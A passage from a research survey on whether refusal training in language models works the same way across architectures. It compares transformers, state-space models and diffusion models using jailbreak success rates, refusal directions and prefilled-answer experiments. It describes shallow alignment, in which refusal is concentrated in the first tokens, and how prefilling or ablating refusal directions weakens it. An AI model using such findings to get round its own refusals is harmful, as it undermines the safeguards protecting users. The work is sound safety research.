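All the signal is at the first token in the first case, and most of it is at the tenth in the second. A model trained on its own answers can therefore learn to recover partway through an answer only if it sometimes does so already. Otherwise, developers have to change the training. Young shows that, past the harm horizon, a reward for recovering would raise the log odds of a recovery token by a fixed amount. If that amount were 4, a probability of 1% would rise to about 36%.

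All positions share the same weights, so training can change the model's predictions for late tokens as a side effect. Young proves that such changes are uncorrelated with expected harm. A high KL divergence late in an answer is therefore poor evidence that the model would recover from a harmful opening.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) supports this general picture. Its training examples put an assessment of the request before the decision about whether to answer it. The trained model differed from the untrained one throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and the difference gradually disappeared afterwards. Learning seems to concentrate around the decision, which in ordinary refusals comes at the start.

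A model that continues a harmful answer may still detect the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's activations at these tokens separated harmful from harmless answers better as the answers got longer. Models may therefore have the information they need to stop but too little training in acting on it.

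The experiments by Qi, Bach, Lyu and their colleagues all used transformers. If the objective is the main cause, the KL divergence between Falcon-Mamba and its base model should also be highest in the first few tokens of a refusal. If the divergence were spread evenly across the refusal, the architecture would matter more than these derivations suggest.

### What the architecture still contributes

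The loss determines the gradient on the logits, but training has to change the weights. For a request x and a step of size η, the change is

Δθ = −η J(x)ᵀ (p − e_y)

where J(x) is again the matrix that relates the logits to the weights, and e_y is a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Two models with the same outputs have the same p − e_y but can have very different J(x), which depends on the architecture and on what the model has already learned.

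This matters most for requests that are not in the training data. The same step changes the logits for another request, x′, by approximately

Δz(x′) ≈ −η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ (p − e_y)

How far a lesson spreads therefore depends on J(x′)J(x)ᵀ, which the loss doesn't determine. Suppose two models represent each request by two numbers, one for danger and one for bluntness, and compute the logit for "Sorry" as a weighted sum of them. Both start by giving "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 and take one step, with η = 1, on a blunt request for bomb-making instructions:

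| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt request: (danger, bluntness) | (1, 0.2) | (0.2, 1) |
| Change in the two weights | (0.95, 0.19) | (0.19, 0.95) |
| Increase in the "Sorry" logit for that request | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Polite request: (danger, bluntness) | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Increase in the "Sorry" logit for the polite request | 0.95 | 0.04 |

Suppose two models learn equally well from an example of refusing a harmful request, but only one becomes much more likely to refuse a polite version of the same request. A shared training objective would lead to similar behaviour on new requests only if the models also represented those requests in similar ways.

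### Different ways of teaching refusal

Another way to judge the objective's influence is to vary it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach three base models to refuse. Plain imitation trained the models to reproduce example answers. Imitation with reasoning used examples that first explained whether the request was safe. The third method, ORPO, used pairs of answers and made the better one more likely relative to the worse.

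The first figure in each cell of the table is the attack success rate on a set of harmful prompts that includes several jailbreaks. The second is the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sounded alarming.

| Base model | No safety training | Plain imitation | Imitation with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5% / 6.0% | 34.3% / 59.6% | 6.7% / 42.8% | 1.2% / 34.4% |
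| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1% / 0.4% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% / 17.2% | 7.4% / 62.4% | 4.3% / 24.0% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Of the three training methods, plain imitation left all three models with the highest attack success rates and the most unnecessary refusals. The training method also affected the models' internals. In every model, plain imitation and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from imitation with reasoning.

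Nguyen and colleagues then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time, to see which ones affected refusal. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after plain imitation was an attention head that worked against refusal. After imitation with reasoning, it was a perceptron in the last layer that promoted refusal. In Gemma too, imitation with reasoning produced an uneven mechanism that relied mainly on perceptrons. But perceptrons dominated in Qwen whichever method they used, so the starting model also mattered.

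These results suggest that how developers teach refusal can affect the mechanism more than the differences between these models do. They are weaker evidence that the loss itself is responsible. Both kinds of imitation use the same cross-entropy loss and differ only in the text the model learns to write. ORPO uses a different loss, yet its refusal directions were closer to those from plain imitation. The content of the examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the loss.

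The comparison has other limitations. ORPO needed pairs of answers, so it used a different dataset of 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. All three models are transformers that differ in details such as the number of layers and attention heads, so the study doesn't test whether the training method would matter more than a switch to a state-space design. Measurements also varied between runs. In two runs of the same ORPO-trained Gemma, the model refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts the first time and complied with them the second time.

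### Models that don't write from left to right

If shallow alignment comes from predicting text from left to right, models that generate text in another order should show a different pattern. Masked diffusion language models, such as LLaDA and Dream, can test this. They start with an answer that is entirely blank. At each denoising step, the model predicts all the blanks at once, keeps some of its predictions and leaves the other positions blank for later steps. It can therefore fill in the last word before the first.

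These models learn by filling in words that the training procedure has hidden at random. The loss is still based on cross-entropy, so each hidden word has an error of p − 1, apart from any weighting. But these models differ from others in which words are hard to predict. A hidden "Sorry" is easy to fill in when "I can't help with that" is visible, but every word is uncertain when the whole answer is hidden. We therefore expect safety training to have the most influence in the early steps of generation, when little of the answer is in place, and the first words to be less special than in other models.

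Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, found that early positions matter as well as early steps. In the safety-trained versions of both models, "sorry" and "can't" appeared as leading predictions mostly within the first 8% of steps and the first 2–8% of positions.

To separate the two effects, the researchers placed the phrase "I'm sorry, I can't help you" at various points in the blank answer before generation began. This fixed the refusal at the earliest possible step while varying its position. The base models gave harmful answers at these rates:

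| Position of the refusal phrase | LLaDA base model | Dream base model |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| At the start | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| A quarter of the way through | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Halfway through | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 41.9% | 60.4% |

Committing a phrase early made LLaDA much safer even when the phrase was near the end of the answer, though the effect on Dream was small at that position. In a left-to-right model, a phrase that far along could not influence the words before it. Wang and colleagues also committed a single refusal word at different steps, which helped the base models most in the first few steps and did little after the eighth. They call this pattern "shallow-step alignment".

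The results only partly fit the training-objective explanation. Early steps were important, as expected, but random masking does not explain why the start of the answer was still the most effective position. The training data may be one reason, since LLaDA opened 97.4% of its safe answers on one benchmark with nearly the same sentence. The measurement may be another, since harmful text can come before a phrase placed late in the answer, and the judge would then count the answer as unsafe.

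Signs of refusal appeared during 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but they were weaker and disappeared sooner than in its safe answers. The model committed to a refusal word in only 4.1% of unsafe answers, compared with 98% of safe ones. As in some left-to-right models, the difficulty was less in detecting harm than in refusing once it was detected.

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a single direction can control refusal in masked diffusion models too. Researchers can find this direction even in tokens before the user's instruction, because the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In left-to-right models, they usually find a useful one only near the end of the prompt.

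Applying the diffusion model's direction to a left-to-right model had no effect. The paper takes this as evidence that such directions depend on architecture, but the test can fail simply because two models use different coordinates.

Few studies of this kind exist so far. *A2D* (2025), which proposes a way to train diffusion models to be safe at any step and in any order, describes the safety alignment of diffusion models as "largely underexplored". A stronger test would be to train a diffusion model and a left-to-right model on identical data, including refusals that don't all begin with an apology. If early positions then stopped mattering in the diffusion model, the habit of opening with "Sorry" would explain their importance better than anything in the loss.

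### New kinds of harm

The training-objective account explains why safety training makes similar changes and leaves similar weaknesses across architectures better than it explains why models refuse harmful requests unlike those in their training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that such training mostly makes existing behaviour more likely and adds no new abilities. On this view, safety training strengthens refusal patterns the model already has and is unlikely to work against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

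That conclusion is too strong if the existing patterns are already linked to a broad concept of harm. But the loss doesn't create that link, so the objective account still relies on something like a concept of harm shared across architectures. Young's proof has the same gap because it considers one prompt at a time. Young acknowledges that a model could be deeply aligned on its training prompts but only shallowly on new ones.

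## Why results from many models do not decide between the explanations

All five explanations imply that safety training should work in many architectures, so finding one more architecture in which it works does little to show which explanation is correct. Existing models also share much of their ancestry, differ from one another in many ways at once, and can refuse the same requests for different reasons. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to train models that differ only in ways the researchers have chosen.

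### Successes that every explanation predicts

A result favours one explanation over another only if the first made it more probable. The likelihood ratio measures by how much: it is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose convergence gives refusal training a 0.95 chance of working in each new model family, and shared data gives it a 0.90 chance. After six independent successes, the ratio is

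(0.95 / 0.90)⁶ ≈ 1.4

Someone who started out undecided between the two would now give convergence a probability of 58%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 56 successes.

A failure is more informative than a success. The probability of a failure is 0.05 under convergence and 0.10 under shared data, so one failure favours shared data by 2 to 1 and offsets the evidence from about 13 successes. But researchers would first have to rule out a mundane cause, such as a badly chosen learning rate.

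A test for which the explanations predict clearly different results is more efficient. Suppose two models learned from texts with nothing in common, and the chance that they agree about unfamiliar borderline requests is 0.8 if convergence is the right explanation and 0.2 if shared data is. If they agree, that result favours convergence by 4 to 1, about as much as 26 of the earlier successes. These probabilities are illustrative, and none of the five explanations is precise enough yet to supply real ones.

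### Models that are not independent

If two models learned from the same text, success in one makes success in the other less surprising, and the second success is worth less as evidence. Suppose we take n measurements with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between every pair. The variance of their average is

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of m independent measurements would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent measurements:

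m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty models correlated at 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about two, independent models. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. As a rough guide, twenty successes would then favour convergence in the earlier example by about 1.1 to 1, compared with 2.9 to 1 if the models were independent.

The value of ρ for refusal is unknown, but correlations between models' errors on other tasks are high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, so the three count as about 1.2 independent models. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the measure, for 15 models making rough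 numerical estimates, so the 15 count as between 1.2 and 1.5 independent models.

Picking one model from each family might not solve the problem. In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find higher correlations between models with the same provider, base architecture or similar size, but more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they differed in both architecture and provider. Convergence would predict this, and so would shared data if the developers of the best models collect similar text. The explanations therefore differ on what causes the same correlation that makes the models poor independent evidence.

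In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to choose more independent models by looking at their outputs. They compressed pairs of responses from 38 models. Two responses that share structure take up less space compressed together than apart. After adjusting for length and the frequency of each character, they found that pairs of models whose responses shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22.

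The study's 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. The uncertainty estimates therefore come from resampling models instead of pairs. Ignoring this dependence, which affects many comparisons between models, can make a study of a few models seem to have hundreds of independent data points.

### What tests of weight lineage can detect

Researchers can at least check whether two models share weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the fact that the hidden units in a perceptron have no natural order. Shuffling the units, along with their connections, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one should be no more similar to unit 17 in the other than to any other unit in that second model. If one model is a fine-tuned copy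 of the other, the units match position by position.

Their simplest test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Shuffle one model's hidden units at random and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
3. Work out how often a shuffled copy is at least as similar as the original. If this almost never happens, the models probably share ancestry.

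Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210. One of the models was trained on 750 billion more tokens after it branched off from Llama 2, and the tests still detected the relationship.

They also found that models with different architectures can share weights. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid and Mistral-7B is a transformer, but the hybrid's embedding layer and some of its attention weights apparently came from Mistral. The two models are therefore not independent tests of the two architectures.

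The tests cannot detect shared data. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if their initial random weights were independent, even if both learned from the same text or one learned from the other's outputs. They trained two OLMo models on the same dataset from different starting weights, and the tests correctly found no relationship. Finding no relationship therefore rules out inherited weights but does not rule out the shared-data explanation.

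Comparing models' outputs cannot replace comparing their weights. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

### Architecture changes along with everything else

Bosco and Srinivasan's five main models came from five developers. Moving from Llama-3.1 to Falcon-Mamba therefore changes the pretraining text, vocabulary, safety examples and training settings as well as the architecture. Transfer succeeded despite these combined changes, but their separate effects could be large and cancel out. Suppose a state-space design lowers the refusal rate on unfamiliar harmful requests by 20 percentage points, and its developer's better safety data raises it by 20. The model would refuse as often as the transformer, and we would wrongly conclude that architecture made no difference.

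Uncontrolled differences between models can make comparisons of capability misleading. Merrill and colleagues report that Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention, scored 33.7 on a set of mathematics tests and Olmo 3 scored 54.6, although both have about 7 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens. They also trained smaller models on the same data, changing only the component that moves information between positions. A purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model slightly outperformed the transformer at all seven sizes they report, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Mamba-2 was about level with the transformer up to 760 million and clearly worse at 1 billion. So the large gap between the released models is weak evidence about recurrent designs in general.

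The models that exist are also an unrepresentative sample of those that could exist. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that developers build models to suit particular research or commercial interests, not to cover the range of possible designs. If nearly all existing models have residual streams and were trained on web text, testing all of them would not show whether refusal training depends on either.

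Frontier developers often disclose too little for outsiders to adjust for these differences. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe several difficulties with models that people can use only through a company's website or programming interface:

- The company may change the model without saying so. Between March and June 2023, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%.
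- The product may include hidden instructions, filters or other software, so its behaviour may not come from the language model.
- Users usually see only text, without the internal activations or the full list of next-token probabilities.

Filters are a particular problem for research on refusal. They might be why GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted attacks that supply the opening of an answer. If so, neither the safety training nor the architecture caused the resistance.

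Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are not sufficient for research on mechanisms. Open weights are sometimes sufficient, but explaining where a mechanism came from may also require the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM provide all of these, but many open-weight models do not.

### Similar refusals from different mechanisms

Even a well-matched pair of models could refuse the same requests by different means. Trott gives a framework for saying how two mechanisms are alike. It starts from a "model instance", which is one architecture with one set of initial parameters trained on one dataset. Mechanisms in two instances can then correspond in five ways:

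- **Function:** they do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
- **Configuration:** they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards a match in function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and any further match strengthens the case. For refusal, the evidence depends on the kind of match. Bosco and Srinivasan matched harm representations across models by rotation, so these correspond in configuration, but the components that gave usable refusal directions differ in position between models.

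Trott tested two of these correspondences on attention heads that mostly attend to the previous token, using four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained with nine random seeds. The heads appeared at a consistent time, after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens), and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation across seeds and sizes. Their position was less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, they formed in layer 3 or 4 depending on the seed.

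These models had the same basic design and were trained on the same text, so differences in position between a transformer and a state-space model are weak evidence that they refuse in different ways. However, Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test what they contributed to the models' predictions.

The position of refusal within the network also varies among transformers. Son and colleagues looked for the attention heads that contributed most to the direction common to safety refusals and knowledge refusals. These heads were in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, but between 12% and 60% of the way through the layers in Gemma.

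To establish that a mechanism does a particular job, researchers need the right kind of evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a claim about a mechanism should state the exact causal quantity in question, the interventions that would measure it, and the alternatives that the evidence can't tell apart. They use refusal as an example and distinguish three levels of evidence:

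| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is readable at that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes the refusal rate | The layer affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the only mechanism, or it works on new jailbreaks |
| For one prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that case | It would work on other prompts |

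Adding a direction to a model's activations may be sufficient to cause refusal without being necessary for it, because the model may have other routes to the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could read about half of them as claiming more than the evidence supports. That figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes". They attribute the problem to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

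They compare a model to an iron filing that may or may not be magnetised. Looking at the filing and weighing it will not show whether it is magnetised, but a magnet will. Similarly, two refusal mechanisms could be indistinguishable on standard prompts and behave differently only under a particular intervention.

Testing the five explanations requires intervening on training, which most interpretability studies do not do. Removing a direction from Falcon-Mamba's activations can show that the direction affects refusal, but not why training produced it. The explanations are about what would have happened if the same model had learned from different text, for example, or with a different architecture.

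### What replication can still establish

Replication is still very effective against an explanation that predicts failure. Suppose someone claims that refusal depends on attention, and so has only a 0.1 chance of working in Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention. If another explanation puts the chance at 0.95, one success favours it by 9.5 to 1. Correlation between models also matters less here, because one clear counterexample refutes the claim that attention is necessary.

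Bosco and Srinivasan report further evidence against such accounts from within transformers. The perceptron handles each position separately, yet its output gave a refusal direction as usable as the one from attention. So a component can yield a usable direction without moving information between positions.

Replication can also be enough for practical purposes, such as building a harm detector for a new model. Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different degrees of certainty about a representation. A yes-or-no detector needs only a match up to a linear map and a shift, but editing a particular piece of knowledge means identifying individual elements.

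Bosco and Srinivasan find the component where harm is most readable, choose the layers, estimate the direction and then calibrate its strength. Reusing one model's settings in another failed, so some of this work must be repeated for each new model. Their steering defence did no better than a simple rule of giving a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires, so much of the practical value may lie in the detector.

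### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easier to tell apart if we consider what each one implies would happen when only one thing changes. We inferred the entries below from the explanations, since their supporters have seldom made such specific predictions. Each entry gives the expected effect on how closely two models agree about harmful requests, both in what they refuse and in how they represent the requests internally.

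| Explanation | Architecture | Corpus | Post-training data | Objective | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Small, and smaller as models grow | Small, if both corpora discuss harm | Refusals change, but representations of harm stay similar | Small | Small |
| Identifiability | None where outputs match | Follows the change in outputs | Large where refusals change | Follows the change in outputs | None where outputs match |
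| Shared data | Small | Large | Large, with different gaps | Small | Small |
| Simplicity | Small, if both designs find the same rule simplest | Large only if it changes which concepts are available | Large only if it changes which rule is simplest | Small | Small, unless rival rules are about equally simple |
| Training objective | Small | Small | Small, unless refusals start later in the answers | Large | Small |

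Almost all the explanations predict that changing the architecture will have little effect, so testing more architectures has done little to decide between them. Changing the training corpus would better separate convergence from shared data, and changing the objective would best test the training-objective account. Identifiability instead predicts that, whatever changes, final representations should stay similar as long as outputs on harmful requests do.

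Some of these predictions depend on conditions that researchers would have to check first. To test the simplicity explanation, they would have to estimate how complex the competing rules are in each architecture before comparing refusals.

### Changing the corpus and the seed

One recent experiment nearly fills two columns of the table. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used base models from *DataDecide* (2025), an open suite of models trained on different corpora. They chose models from 25 corpora, with three pretraining runs on each, all with the same transformer architecture and 1 billion parameters. They gave each base model the same safety training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

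They then gave each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one. For every pair of models, they calculated the correlation between these rates, corrected for sampling noise.

| What the two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same corpus, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

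Changing the pretraining run had about five times the effect of also changing the corpus. The order was the same for all 25 corpora, and the run's effect also appeared in smaller models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. The automated judge missed many refusals, but human labels on four models showed the same kind of difference.

The seed seems to matter less than the particular run. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same seed, the resulting models agreed with those from the original run at about 0.84, only slightly more than models from different seeds did. Tiny differences in the hardware's calculations had evidently built up during training. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the data order, had no detectable effect on agreement.

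None of the five explanations predicts that chance differences in training would so strongly affect which requests a model fails to refuse. Simplicity could accommodate this if several rules are about equally simple, and identifiability could if the runs differ in their outputs. Supporters of convergence could reply that a correlation of 0.8 is still high, but some prompts are harder than others for any model, so their results would agree even without a shared mechanism.

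The result also provides a baseline that comparisons between architectures have lacked. Two transformers with the same training data correlate at only 0.81, so a correlation of 0.80 between a transformer and a Mamba model would be little evidence that architecture matters.

How often models failed and which prompts they failed on depended on different factors. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These estimates are imprecise, and the corpus's share could be anywhere from 12% to 70%. Shared data could therefore matter more for how safe a model is overall than for which prompts it fails on.

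All 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples, so the shared-data explanation could account for their agreement. Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on one corpus with different safety data, and the effect of the pretraining run was almost the same. This shows that the effect isn't specific to one safety dataset, but it doesn't measure how much changing the safety data alters which requests a model refuses.

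### A factorial experiment

In a factorial experiment, researchers train a model for every combination of the factors they want to study. This shows the effect of each factor and also whether it depends on the others. Suppose that the refusal rates on unfamiliar harmful requests were as follows:

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 80% | 60% |
| State-space model | 78% | 58% |

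Here the corpus makes a difference of 20 points and the architecture a difference of 2. But suppose the state-space model had scored 60% on corpus A and 80% on corpus B. Both architectures would average 70%, and so would both corpora, even though changing either factor alone would shift the score by 20 points. A researcher who varied only one factor at a time could miss that the effect of each depends on the other.

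A full test of the explanations might have these factors:

- **Architecture:** a transformer and a state-space model with the same vocabulary and about the same size.
- **Corpus:** ordinary web text, and other web text with most discussion of harm removed.
- **Post-training data:** two sets of safety examples by different writers, with refusals that begin in different ways.
- **Objective:** imitation of example answers, and training on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompts.
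- **Seed:** three pretraining runs for each combination of architecture and corpus.

This would need 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 pretraining runs. Post-training each base model in four ways would give 48 models. Tang and colleagues used a similar approach to study subliminal learning.

Researchers would measure how often each model refuses unfamiliar requests, including harmless ones that sound alarming. They would also compare the models' representations of harm, aligning them only by rotation because a more flexible map can create a match. Untrained copies of the models would serve as a baseline. They would then remove the harm direction from each model to see whether refusals fell. The 48 models form 1,128 pairs, but the analysis should treat the 12 pretraining runs as the independent units.

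Changing the architecture without changing anything else may be the hardest part. A Gated DeltaNet layer has more parameters than an attention layer with the same settings, so Merrill and colleagues gave Olmo Hybrid fewer and differently sized heads. They also found that its scores after post-training fell sharply without two settings in the software that ran it. A researcher who didn't know this might attribute the low scores to the architecture. The best learning rate may also differ between architectures, so using the same rate for both could put one at a disadvantage.

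### Existing models and the smallest useful version

Several open suites already vary one or two of these factors. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes repeated training runs with different seeds, and *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares corpora under a single training procedure. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares transformers, recurrent models and mixtures of the two. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) pairs released hybrids with their closest non-hybrid counterparts.

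| Models | What varies | What stays the same | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PolyPythias* | Seed (10 per size) | Architecture, corpus | 410 million |
| *DataDecide* | Corpus (25), seed | Architecture | 1 billion |
| *Open-sci-ref-0.02* | Corpus (9) | Training procedure | Not compared here |
| *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* | Architecture | Corpus | 1.3 billion |
| Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid | Architecture | Nearly all training data | 7 billion |

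*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) combined two such suites, using PolyPythias to study how seeds affect social bias and DataDecide to study how corpora affect it. But combining suites in this way can't show whether one factor changes the effect of another. None of the suites in the table varies both architecture and corpus, and most of their models have had no safety training.

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are the best pair of large models for a first comparison of architectures. The final two stages of their instruction training used identical data, although an earlier stage for the hybrid included new examples of tool use. IBM's Granite 4.0 includes another pair with the same data recipe, but outsiders don't know how closely its developers matched the rest of the training. Each of these designs was pretrained only once, so a difference within a pair could be due to chance variation between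 training runs.

The smallest useful factorial experiment could build on DataDecide. Researchers would choose two corpora with very different sources and take the three existing 1-billion-parameter transformers trained on each. They would then train six state-space models on the same text and apply two kinds of safety training separately to each of the twelve base models, producing 24 models from six new pretraining runs. Training the new models on different hardware should have little effect on the results, since Chang and colleagues found no detectable effect from moving to their own hardware.

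A well-funded laboratory could afford the six runs. Producing all of DataDecide took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors. Even if the 75 largest runs had used all of that time, six runs of that size would take about 66,000 hours, and the true figure should be much lower.

Three runs per combination are probably the minimum. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two corpora using one model each gave the wrong order 23% of the time. A single model's failure rate typically differed from the average for its corpus by 3.4 percentage points. If state-space models vary as much, the small experiment could detect an average difference between architectures of about four percentage points, but not a much smaller one.

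This version would leave out the training objective, and two ordinary web corpora might both discuss harm at length. It could still separate the effects of architecture, corpus and safety data, which no comparison of released models has done. Researchers could also repeat it cheaply with models of 150 million and 300 million parameters. Of the five explanations, only convergence clearly predicts that the difference between architectures will shrink as the models grow.
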